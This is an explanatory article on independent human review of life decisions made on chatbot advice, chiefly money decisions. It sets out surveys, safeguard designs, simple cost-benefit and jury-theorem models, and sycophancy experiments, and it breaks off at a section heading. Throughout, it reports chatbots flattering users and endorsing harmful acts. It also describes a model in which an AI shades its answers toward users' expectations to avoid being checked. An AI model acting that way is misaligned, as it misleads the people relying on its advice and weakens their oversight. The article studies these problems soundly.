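# Independent human review of consequential decisions advised by AI

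## What independent review is meant to prevent

In an independent review of an AI-advised decision, another person checks a choice that someone is about to make, or has just made, on the advice of an AI system. In the strict sense, the reviewer has no stake in the outcome and forms a view before seeing either the AI's advice or the first person's conclusion. Independent review applies to consequential decisions, whose possible harm is large or hard to reverse, such as cashing in a pension, refusing an operation or leaving a marriage. The advice comes mostly from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies to almost any question.

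Many people already turn to AI for advice about money. A Gallup poll found that 18% of US adults had sought financial guidance from AI in the past year (Cohen, 2026, *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed*). In Britain, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the Financial Conduct Authority on AI in consumer finance, found that 29% of people who had recently shopped for or switched a pension had used AI to help, though that group was only about 250 of the 5,026 people surveyed. Respondents used AI most for debt advice, investments and pensions, where mistakes are expensive, and least for home and car insurance.

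### From conversation to decision

A person asking a chatbot about money usually starts with a question and a few personal details. The chatbot recommends something and gives reasons based on those details. The person objects, adds a worry or asks for reassurance, and each message becomes part of the text the chatbot uses to write its next reply. After an hour, the recommendation closely fits the person's own account of their situation and has the same omissions. The person can then close the chat and fill in a form without anyone else having heard the question.

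Mills calls the AI at this stage a consultant. It compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. At the next stage, the AI prepares the transaction and the human only approves it, which leaves less time for anyone to step in.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people act on a chatbot's advice. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked them two to three weeks later what they had done. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, about 75% said they had followed the advice. The rate stayed above 60% for advice that the researchers' grading software rated as high-stakes, so people did not become noticeably more selective as the stakes rose. The 75% figure should be discounted somewhat, because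 it relies on self-reports and 59.5% of a comparison group who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

Trading records are stronger evidence. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant on a US wealth-management platform to their later trades. Gupta (2026), Baldinger's doctoral supervisor, reports in *Your Portfolio on AI*, an account of the study, that within ten trading days investors had acted on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some of these investors would presumably have bought anyway. Answers that drew on the investor's holdings had the strongest link with purchases.

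In other experiments, people did not simply follow the advice they were given. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donated about the same amount in all three groups. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Donating to charity is very different from transferring a pension, and neither result rules out people going from chatting with an AI to acting on its advice, but both show that this doesn't happen automatically.

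### Three ways the advice does harm

Denise, a hypothetical saver, is 61 and has $420,000 in a target-date fund, which shifts from shares towards safer assets as its holder nears retirement. She has spent most of a Sunday discussing her savings with a chatbot and now has a form to transfer them open. The conversation could have gone wrong in any of three ways.

The advice may be wrong. The chatbot may have misstated the tax due on a withdrawal, or recommended a portfolio that no competent adviser would. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models and found that the models proposed undiversified portfolios, chosen mainly by how much media attention a company received. Baldinger's investors, by contrast, were mostly told to buy index funds, which spread money across a whole market. The difference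 may be partly due to the question, since Carlin and colleagues were collecting stock picks. If Denise's chatbot is wrong, she also has less recourse than she would against a licensed adviser. Only about two in five people in the survey for Mills could correctly identify what protection applies when they take financial advice from such tools.

The advice may instead endorse a bad decision the user already wanted to make. Suppose Denise has wanted for a year to put half her savings into her nephew's restaurant, and the chatbot calls the plan generous and well thought out. Every fact in the conversation could be correct, but the fault is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. *The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the Frankfurt finance institute SAFE, reports a similar effect in an investment experiment with 374 participants.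 Access to a chatbot drew more people into the stock market but also strengthened their tendency to look for confirmation of what they already thought.

The chatbot may also persuade Denise to make a choice she would have rejected had she heard the case against it as fully as the case for it. She asked only about fees, and by evening she has agreed to move everything into gold. Persuasive AI advice is any AI advice that shifts a belief or choice, justified or not, so persuasion alone is not a harm. But it gives power to whoever configures the system. In December 2025 the platform in Baldinger's study rewrote its assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to recommend specific securities, then reversed the change in January. Gupta reports that funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points while the new instructions were in force and fell by 8 points afterwards. Those investors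 were probably better off as a result, but a less scrupulous operator could change the instructions to sell gold.

Real conversations mix these harms, but each calls for a different check. An accountant can quickly spot the tax error. The restaurant plan contains no error, and Denise will describe it to a reviewer as favorably as she did to the chatbot. In the gold case, a reviewer who reads the chatbot's arguments first may also find them persuasive.

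### The three safeguards

A **second opinion** is another qualified person's judgement on the same decision. Denise would show a financial planner her accounts, explain her aims, and ask what the planner would do in her place. The planner would probably catch the tax error and would at least ask how many restaurants the nephew has run. A second opinion need not be independent. The planner might earn a commission on the new investment, for example, or start from the chatbot's plan.

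A **cooling-off period** is time set aside for reconsideration, and it comes in two forms. With a cancellation right, Denise's transfer goes through on Monday and she has, say, fourteen days to undo it. With a waiting period, she submits the form on Monday and the money stays put for fourteen days. Neither provides new information by itself, but both allow time for her enthusiasm to fade and for her to look up the tax rules or mention the plan to somebody. She can also use those two weeks to ask the chatbot for reassurance every night.

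**Outside consultation** is contact with a person outside the transaction before the decision takes effect. That person might be a licensed adviser, who may also give a second opinion, or a trusted contact whom Denise has named to her plan provider in advance. A trusted contact needs no expertise and doesn't judge the decision. Denise's sister may know nothing about gold and still ask why Denise had never mentioned it before Sunday. Myra Cheng, who studies sycophancy at Stanford, says of relationships more generally that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, and that such friction can be productive (Stanford University, 2026). Many people consult family about money without being required to. In the Gallup poll, 35% had gone to a parent, sibling or other relative for financial guidance, and about two in ten had gone to a friend (Fortune, 2026).

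### Design choices

Whom a check reaches depends on whether it is voluntary or compulsory. A voluntary check reaches people who already suspect they need one, so it would miss Denise, who has no such suspicion at the end of her Sunday. Mills classes 19% of UK adults as both confident with AI and uncritical of it, and they seem the least likely to volunteer. A compulsory check would reach them, but it would also cover everyone whose decision was fine.

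Review can also be advisory, so that Denise can transfer the money even if the planner objects, or binding, so that the planner can block the transfer. Binding review protects her from a mistake she is determined to make, but it also exposes her to the planner's mistakes.

The timing of a review matters because people find it hard to let go of a conclusion once they have reached it. Debt advisers and consumer groups told Mills that some clients had received incorrect information from a chatbot, and that advisers then struggled to steer them back to a safer course. Denise can change course more easily if the review happens before she submits the form, because afterwards she may face a tax bill and a changed market price, and have a decision to defend.

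The remaining choice is whether the reviewer sees the AI's advice first. Clients of the firm Cohen describes now consult ChatGPT before they meet their adviser, so the adviser may start from the chatbot's answer. Seeing the answer first helps the reviewer find specific errors, but the reviewer may also adopt the chatbot's framing of the question. One compromise is for the reviewer to write down a view based on the facts alone, then read the conversation.

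The Star's *Feeling 'amateur' at retirement planning, they asked AI for help* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes Caitlyn Yingling, a 32-year-old recruiter who found her retirement account invested for someone who had retired in 2015. On ChatGPT's advice, she changed the target date to 2060 and raised her share of stocks from 40% to 80%. She then went over the changes with an adviser her employer provided for free. The adviser noticed that the money she had already saved was still invested under the old settings, and asked about her monthly spending and how long she expected to live, which the chatbot had not asked about. Her review was voluntary, advisory and after the fact, and the adviser started from the changes she had made. The adviser still found a substantial mistake, but it was in how she had carried out the advice, and whether 80% in stocks suited her was harder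 to judge.

### Officials and managers

The same reasoning applies when the person taking advice is a civil servant drafting a brief or a manager choosing whom to hire. The main difference is that other people bear the consequences. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines written by Helming and Marsh in June 2026 for the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch, proposes that every piece of work a chatbot might shape should have a named owner and a separate person who checks it. In its worked example, an official writing a brief on traffic congestion lists the interested parties and the trade-offs before opening the chatbot, and sends the list to a manager. The manager can later see what changed and ask whether the official or the chatbot changed it. This is not strictly independent review, because the manager belongs to the same department and reads the chatbot-assisted work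 before judging it, but it does leave a record of what the official thought beforehand.

Helming and Marsh also warn of rubber-stamping, where someone approves the work without examining it. Financial regulators share this worry. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human check at each step. Colorado's new hiring rules presume that an AI score influenced any decision if the person making it saw the score first, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026).

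### The test of net benefit

A review requirement is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the delay, the expense and the good decisions it stops. Stopping some bad decisions is not enough, since almost any obstacle would do that.

The harm done by stopping good decisions is the easiest to overlook. Baldinger estimates that adopting the AI assistant cut the return investors lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year. On a balance of $420,000, that is about $1,800 a year, which such investors would lose if a rule scared them off. Surveys don't settle how often AI advice turns out well. In one by the personal-finance company NerdWallet, 39% of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's money advice said it had helped their finances and 29% said it had hurt. In another, by Intuit Credit Karma, more than half of those who had acted on AI financial advice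 said they had made a poor decision or a mistake as a result. Both surveys rely on people judging their own choices, and a person can make a mistake without ending up worse off overall.

The burden of compulsory review would fall unevenly. According to the Gallup poll reported in The Commercial Record (2026), about eight in ten US adults have at least some confidence in financial advisers, but only a third of those who sought financial advice used one. In Britain, only 9% of people receive financial advice in a given year. A compulsory second opinion would therefore send many people to a service they do not now use, and some would drop the decision instead, whether it was good or bad. Delay matters little for a pension that has sat untouched for a decade, but a great deal for a job offer that expires on Friday.

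Simpler remedies might also prevent some of the harm that human review is meant to prevent. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its output with "wait a minute" made it more critical. If changes like that removed most of the flattery, compulsory human review would prevent less harm but take just as much work.

### Evidence from other fields

Few researchers have tested these requirements on AI advice. Most of the evidence concerns patients who seek a second doctor, buyers with a right to cancel, investors whose brokers may telephone a relative, and laboratory volunteers who revise their estimates after hearing someone else's. How well this evidence applies to Denise depends on what went wrong with her advice. A misdiagnosis resembles the tax error quite closely, so a second doctor's success in catching one is encouraging. That success is much less relevant to the restaurant, because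 the doctor who made the misdiagnosis was not flattering the patient.

Cooling-off periods may not protect Denise from a chatbot's persuasion, even though sales law looks like the better match for that problem. If a cooling-off period works by separating the buyer from the seller, it depends on the seller leaving, as a door-to-door seller does, and the chatbot stays on Denise's phone during the wait.

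In older studies of second opinions, the second doctor could not have asked the same chatbot as the first, but a reviewer today, such as Denise's planner, can. Two people who have consulted similar systems may make mistakes on the same cases, known as correlated errors, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. Helming and Marsh advise treating such agreement as shared influence rather than consensus.

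Many studies count how often a reviewer disagreed or a person changed course, which doesn't show whether the review led to a better decision. If the planner talks Denise out of the transfer, that counts as a change of course whether the transfer would have helped or hurt her financially.

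## What theory predicts about independent review

A reviewer who talks people out of bad decisions will also talk some people out of good ones, and a simple model shows how the two add up. Out of N decisions, a share b would turn out to be harmful. The reviewer objects to a share s of the harmful decisions and a share f of the good ones. People follow a share h of the objections and ignore the rest. That gives two totals:

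- harmful decisions avoided = N × b × s × h
- good decisions stopped = N × (1 − b) × f × h

Suppose 1,000 savers like Denise take their AI-advised plans to a financial planner. In this invented example, one plan in ten is harmful (b = 0.1), the planner objects to 60% of the harmful plans and 10% of the good ones (s = 0.6, f = 0.1), and half the savers who hear an objection drop their plan (h = 0.5). The planner objects to 60 of the 100 harmful plans, and 30 of those savers drop theirs. The planner also objects to 90 of the 900 good plans, and 45 of those savers drop theirs. Although the planner is six times as likely to object to a harmful plan as to a good one, the objections stop more good plans than harmful ones because there are nine times as many good plans.

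On these numbers, ignoring the planner's objection can be reasonable. Only 60 of the 150 objections concern a harmful plan, so an objection raises the chance that Denise's plan is harmful from 10% to 40%. That should worry her, but the plan is still more likely to be good than harmful. Approval only cuts the chance of harm from 10% to about 5%, since 40 of the 850 plans the planner approves are harmful.

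Binding review sets h to 1, which doubles both totals, to 60 and 90, without changing their ratio. The ratio improves only if people can tell good objections from bad ones. If savers dropped 70% of the harmful plans the planner objected to and only 30% of the good ones, review would avoid 42 harmful decisions and stop 27 good ones. With AI advice, the opposite seems at least as likely, because a saver whose chatbot has praised a bad plan at length may be the least willing to accept an objection to it. If savers dropped 30% of the harmful plans and 50% of the good ones, review would avoid 18 harmful decisions and stop 45 good ones.

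### Why stakes matter

Thirty harmful decisions avoided can easily be worth more than 45 good ones stopped. Let L be the average loss from a harmful decision, G the average gain from a good one, and c the cost of one review, including the delay. Review pays when

b × s × h × L > (1 − b) × f × h × G + c

If reviews cost nothing, h cancels out, and the planner in the example does more good than harm whenever L is more than 1.5 times G. If reviews cost money, h matters a lot, because the planner charges the same fee whether or not anyone heeds the review.

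The fee is also the reason to review only high-stakes decisions. Suppose a harmful plan loses 10% of the money at stake, a good plan gains 2%, and a review costs $200. For every dollar at stake, the review saves an average of 0.3 cents by preventing harm and loses 0.09 cents by stopping good plans, a net gain of 0.21 cents before the fee. That gain is $882 on Denise's $420,000, well above the fee, but only about $10 on a $5,000 decision. Review breaks even at roughly $95,000, so sending every smaller decision to a planner would waste money even though the planner's judgement was just as good.

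A stakes threshold doesn't make a bad reviewer worth using. If the planner objected to 40% of the good plans instead of 10%, the average review would lose money even before the fee, and the losses would be greatest on the largest decisions. The threshold also assumes that c stays the same as the stakes rise, which is reasonable for a planner's fee but wrong for a delay that could make someone lose a job or a house. People can also avoid the threshold by splitting up a large decision, as Denise could by moving her savings in five transfers of $84,000.

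The stakes also depend on whether a decision can be reversed. L is small for a decision that someone can easily undo, whatever the sum involved, and very large for an operation that nobody can reverse. Selecting cases for review by risk as well as stakes is better in principle, provided that questions about the plan can identify the riskier cases. If a few questions identified a group of savers in which 30% of plans were harmful, the break-even point for that group would fall to about $24,000.

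### A reviewer who reads the AI's argument first

These results all depend on s, the share of harmful plans that the reviewer spots. Suppose the planner first reads Denise's conversation with the chatbot, finds it convincing, and now objects to only 20% of harmful plans. Review then avoids 10 harmful decisions instead of 30. If the planner still objects to 10% of the good plans, an approved plan is almost as likely to be harmful as an unreviewed one (9% against 10%). The break-even stake rises from about $95,000 to $2 million.

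That may be too pessimistic, because a planner the chatbot has persuaded would probably also object to fewer good plans. If f falls by the same two-thirds, review stops 15 good plans, and the break-even stake is about $286,000. Denise's plan would still qualify, but most people's would not.

The planner and the chatbot now make correlated errors, so the second judgement adds little to the first. The classic account of why this matters starts from a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct, when each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority becomes more reliable and its accuracy approaches certainty, because members who are wrong tend to be outvoted by members who are right. If each member is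 right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority in a group of eleven is right 92% of the time.

Independence here requires more than keeping people from conferring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret and never meet can still make correlated errors, because they have read the same reports or learned the same way of thinking about the problem. For example, two planners who don't know each other can both be misled by the same omission from Denise's account.

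Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury sharing one body of evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, rather than certainty. If one conversation with an AI adviser in six gives a misleading picture of the person's situation, then reviewers who read only the conversation can be right at most about five times in six, however many reviewers there are.

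An invented example shows how average accuracy can hide this. The conversation misleads reviewers in one case out of six. Each reviewer is right 20% of the time in those cases and 80% of the time in the others, where the conversation gives a fair picture. Their average accuracy is 70%, the same as that of Condorcet's jurors above, but a majority of eleven is right only 83% of the time instead of 92%. In the misleading cases, the majority is right about 1% of the time, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. In a case like the restaurant's, about nine of the eleven would wrongly approve on average. One reviewer who telephones the nephew and asks for his accounts would help more than ten who reread the chat.

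### Asking a second AI

The cheapest reviewer is another chatbot, and the planner may well consult one too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall in exact proportion. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison probably overstates the difference. Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures also come from an earlier paper by other researchers.

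Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, since two models can be wrong in different ways. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

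Using more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. It also found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Consulting a chatbot from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

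It is less clear whether these shared errors spread to human reviewers. Spiro also checked whether forecasts drifted towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT launched. They did, but no more than one would expect from forecasters learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also beat all three models by a wide margin, and had less reason to copy them than a busy planner does.

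### Calling the reviewer only when human and AI disagree

Reviewing every decision is expensive, so an obvious way to save money is to use the AI as the first check and bring in a second person only for disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule under the name "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

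Let pH be the accuracy of each human and pA the accuracy of the AI, and assume that their errors are independent. The rule reaches the right answer in three ways:

- The first human and the AI are both right: pH × pA.
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong, and the second human is right: pH × (1 − pA) × pH.
- The first human is wrong, the AI is right, and the second human is right: (1 − pH) × pA × pH.

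Adding these gives

accuracy = pH·pA + pH²(1 − pA) + (1 − pH)·pA·pH

With humans who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the three terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, and the total is 0.826. The combination is therefore more accurate than the AI, either human, or a majority vote of three humans, which would score 0.784. It also needs fewer people than the vote. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show that the expected number of people is one plus the chance that the first human and the AI disagree, which here gives 1.38. The three-person vote needs 2.42 on average, even if the third person votes only to break a tie.

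The advantage over the AI disappears as the AI improves. The rule departs from the AI's answer only when both humans reject it, so it helps only if two humans who agree are more likely to be right than the AI. Someone who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3 of being right. Two such people who judge independently and agree have combined odds of about 5.4 to 1, or an accuracy of 84.5%. If the AI is more accurate than that, they will be wrong more often than right when they overrule it. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the rule is right 86.8% of the time. Empirically, the rule beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, but did worse than the AI alone in all six datasets in the companion paper.

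With ordinary AI advice, a person who disagrees with the AI must decide whether to give way, and the accuracy of the final decision depends on how well they do this. In the 70% and 80% example, they would match the rule by accepting 70% of the correct advice they disagreed with and rejecting 70% of the wrong advice. The second human achieves the same result by answering the question correctly 70% of the time, without having to judge the AI. The rule is therefore more accurate if people are better at answering questions than at judging advice about them.

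Independence matters as much here as it did for Condorcet. If the second person sides with the AI in every dispute, accuracy falls to 0.80, the AI's own score, and the second person's time is wasted. If the second person always sides with the first, accuracy falls to 0.70, so a planner who is too eager to please the client lowers accuracy more than one who defers to the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* models intermediate cases by giving each later judge some probability of copying the first. When the humans and the AI nearly always agree, no combination of accuracies lets the rule beat both the AI and a human majority.

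A more basic problem is that the rule assumes Denise decides first and alone. She built her plan with the chatbot over an afternoon, so by the end they agree, and the rule never triggers a call to the planner. The chatbot agrees with her straight away when it flatters her about the restaurant, and she agrees with it by evening when it persuades her about gold. A disagreement rule can work for two radiologists and a program reading the same scan. To make it work for Denise, somebody would have to get her to write down her decision before she opened the chat, and then put the question to the AI without revealing her answer.

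### Checking only the surprises

Most people follow a looser version of this rule without any regulation. They accept an answer that fits what they already thought and look more closely at one that doesn't. The habit saves effort, but Cheng and Reshidi (2026) argue in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that it can produce sycophancy. They drop the assumption, made in all the calculations above, that checking leaves the original advice unchanged. Doctors may recommend differently when they know that a colleague will review the case, a response called the sentinel effect. Cheng and Reshidi ask what the equivalent would be for an AI company.

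In their model, a user has a prior estimate of some quantity and has shared that estimate with the AI. The company advertises a certain level of reliability, but its AI may be less reliable on this user's topic, and the user can't tell. The company sets in advance how the AI turns its own best estimate into an answer. The company wants the user to believe that the AI is as reliable as advertised. After reading the answer, the user may check it, and a check reveals the truth.

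A very reliable AI has good information of its own, so its answers depend little on the user's prior beliefs and are often far from them. A less reliable AI that reports honestly gives answers closer to those beliefs, which reveals that it is less reliable. Its company therefore gains by exaggerating, which means moving answers further from what the user expected, rather than by flattering the user. If the user checks every answer with the same probability, exaggeration is always the best policy, and more checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

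Suppose Denise says she expects the restaurant to return 8% a year, and the AI's best estimate is 2%. Cheng and Reshidi illustrate their results with an AI much less reliable on the topic than advertised. With their values, the AI would report about −3% if users checked no answers, about 1% if they checked a quarter of all answers at random, and about 1.6% if they checked every answer.

If users check surprising answers more often, the company gains by moving answers towards the user's prior, where checks are less likely. A check hurts the less reliable AI even when it has reported honestly, because its honest estimates tend to be further from the truth. In the paper's example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches the user's view to a quarter for a surprising one, and the AI moves its answer towards the user's view in about 85% of cases. Denise would probably hear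 a figure between 2% and 8%, although nobody has rewarded the AI for agreeing with her.

This is a strong reason not to make review depend on the user being surprised. A surprise trigger misses the flattering answers that most need review, and it gives the company a reason to produce more of them. In the counting model, if 70 of the 100 harmful plans came from answers that the savers had hoped for, a surprise trigger would send only 30 to the planner. The planner would object to 18, and savers would drop 9. A trigger based on the size or reversibility of the decision doesn't depend on whether the answer was welcome, so it avoids this incentive to flatter.

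However, Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes it the company's best policy for the AI to report truthfully. In the restaurant example, checking everything still leaves a small exaggeration, although an answer of 1.6% instead of 2% seems tolerable in exchange for getting rid of the flattery.

The model assumes that users know the company's reporting policy and that a check reveals the exact truth, which a planner's opinion of a restaurant does not. Cheng and Reshidi argue that a less exact check would be weaker evidence about the AI but would leave the incentive to avoid scrutiny in place. Their argument does not establish that companies actually respond to checking in this way. Training on ratings from people who prefer agreeable answers is a simpler explanation for sycophancy, though both causes could contribute. Either explanation counts against using the user's surprise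 to trigger review, because an answer that flatters users is unlikely to surprise them.

### When the reviewer is the same person, later

With a cooling-off period, Denise reviews her own decision some days later. She has the same information and has read the same conversation, so her errors may be highly correlated with those she made on the first Sunday, but her mood may have changed. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) models this change in mood. It concludes that neither a compulsory wait nor a right to return the product is always better for consumers than the other, and that neither is certain to help them. The published version (Michel and Stenzel, 2021) keeps this main conclusion.

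Buyers in the model are either keen or lukewarm, and their mood can change from one period to the next. They have projection bias, so they expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. A single firm sets its price knowing this. With a compulsory wait, a buyer signs a letter of intent and must confirm it in the next period. With a return right, the buyer receives the product, finds out what it is worth to them, and can send it back for a full refund.

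An online investing course, again with invented numbers, is worth $100 to someone who is keen when it starts and $20 to someone who is lukewarm. Each mood is equally likely both at purchase and when the course starts, so the true average value is $60. Projection bias leads keen buyers to expect $80 and lukewarm buyers to expect $40. The firm can charge $80 and sell only to the keen half, who lose $20 each on average, or charge $40 and sell to everyone. Which price it chooses depends on the rules and on what the course costs to provide.

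| Cost of providing the course | Rule | Price | Who ends up with it | Average gain per consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | No rule | $80 | Half | −$10 |
| $24 | Compulsory wait | $40 | Everyone | +$20 |
| $24 | Return right | $100 | A quarter | $0 |
| $40 | No rule | $80 | Half | −$10 |
| $40 | Compulsory wait | $80 | A quarter | −$5 |
| $40 | Return right | $100 | A quarter | $0 |

When the course costs $24 to provide, the wait is better for consumers than the return right. With the wait, only people who are keen twice would confirm at $80, and they are a quarter of the market, so the firm earns more by cutting the price to $40 and selling to everyone. With the return right, keen buyers will pay $100 up front because they can send the course back if their interest fades. Those who keep it pay exactly what it is worth to them, so they gain nothing. When the course costs $40 to provide,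 selling to everyone at $40 earns the firm nothing, so the wait leaves the price at $80 and the remaining buyers still overpay. The return right is then better for consumers because they break even.

If the firm was already selling to everyone at a low price, a waiting period only delays delivery. A right to return the product never hurts consumers in the basic model, but only because the model assumes that returns cost nothing.

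Much of this works through prices, and a chatbot doesn't set the price of Denise's gold, but the assumption about moods carries over. Michel and Stenzel's waiting period works because half the keen buyers have lost interest by the time they must confirm. With the chatbot still available, Denise may stay keen until the money has gone. The return right depends on buyers learning, before the deadline, what they have bought. Two weeks may be long enough to judge an investing course, but Denise would learn almost nothing from owning part of a restaurant for that long.

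A cancellation right can also change the advice if the adviser loses money when people cancel. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) models a seller who privately learns how well a product suits a customer and then advises the customer whether to buy it. Suppose a contract costs the customer $1,000, and the seller spends $100 to set it up and another $600 if it runs its full term. If customers who cancel get back $600, the seller makes $300 whether or not they cancel, so it recommends the contract to everyone. If they get back the full $1,000, the seller loses $100 on each cancellation, so it recommends the contract only to customers whose chance of cancelling is below 75%.

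More generous refunds aren't always better. Buyers who distrust the seller already push it to offer good terms, because they wouldn't otherwise believe its advice. A law that demands still better terms then leads to wasteful cancellations. Credulous buyers don't create this pressure, so a legal minimum helps them. The fifth of UK adults whom Mills describes as confident with AI and uncritical of it look a lot like these credulous buyers.

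A right to cancel gives the company behind an AI adviser a reason to make it more careful if the company loses money when customers cancel. The wealth-management platform in Baldinger's study wrote its assistant's instructions, and a platform like that would have this reason if it bore the loss on cancelled purchases. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot and earns nothing from the sale has no such reason, however generous the refund.

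## Experiments on the effects of sycophantic and persuasive AI advice

The counting model assumes a value for b, the share of harmful decisions. Researchers can't ethically let people lose their pensions to measure b, but they can test whether talking to an AI moves people further towards what they already wanted, as Denise's chatbot might with the restaurant, or towards whatever the AI argues for, as in the gold example.

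### Flattery in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Its headline figure, that the models did so 49% more often than humans, is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. On 3,027 general requests for advice, 39% of the human replies that took a clear position endorsed the user's action. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%. The gap ranged from 38 points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing lies, forged signatures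 and other harmful acts.

Maier and colleagues object that most of the human replies came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. In their own donation experiment, the human advisers were ordinary participants in a live chat, and 47% of them affirmed the other person's plan, compared with 87% of the AI advisers. The argumentativeness of Reddit users therefore can't explain the whole gap between human and AI advisers.

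Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to test how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in one of four quarrels whom Reddit users had blamed and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. One version of the AI flattered them about as much as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of their behaviour.

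In the imagined quarrels, flattered participants rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 1 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. After flattery, 50% apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person, compared with 75% after disapproval. The differences were smaller for real conflicts, at 1 point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same paper that the conflicts were fairly minor because they wanted to avoid distressing anyone.

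Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, had 6 to 9% more trust in the AI that gave them, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not noticeably weaken its effect on their judgement. A neutral, machine-like tone made no difference either. A warning label on AI advice therefore seems to be a poor substitute for human review.

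### Choices with money at stake

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether chatbots, by flattering people, push them towards more extreme versions of what they first had in mind. The study used 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or sharing $3 with a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to an AI for about three minutes. One version of the AI imitated ordinary ChatGPT, and another was instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

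The ordinary version was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supporting the participant's leaning. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). Chatting with the ordinary version reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting considerations to 77% and removed most of this convergence, but it did not leave the groups further apart than they were without a chat.

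Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic AI would make choices diverge. The researchers had just answered a question about how sycophantic the AI would be, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that the AI gave people useful information despite slanting it. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary AI reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when the AI stated more facts. Longer chats did not produce more convergence, so extra time to think is an unlikely explanation. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, perhaps because they had learned to discount its flattery.

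These results weaken the case for a review rule that applies only to AI-advised decisions. If AI advice improves the average decision, such a rule would check the better decisions and leave the unaided ones unreviewed. A rule based on the size of the decision avoids this problem. However, the convergence in these results may not be improvement, because most of the 30 tasks had no correct answer and two people can converge when one of them abandons a better choice. The stakes were also small, so participants weren't defending plans they had long been attached to.

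### How both results can be right

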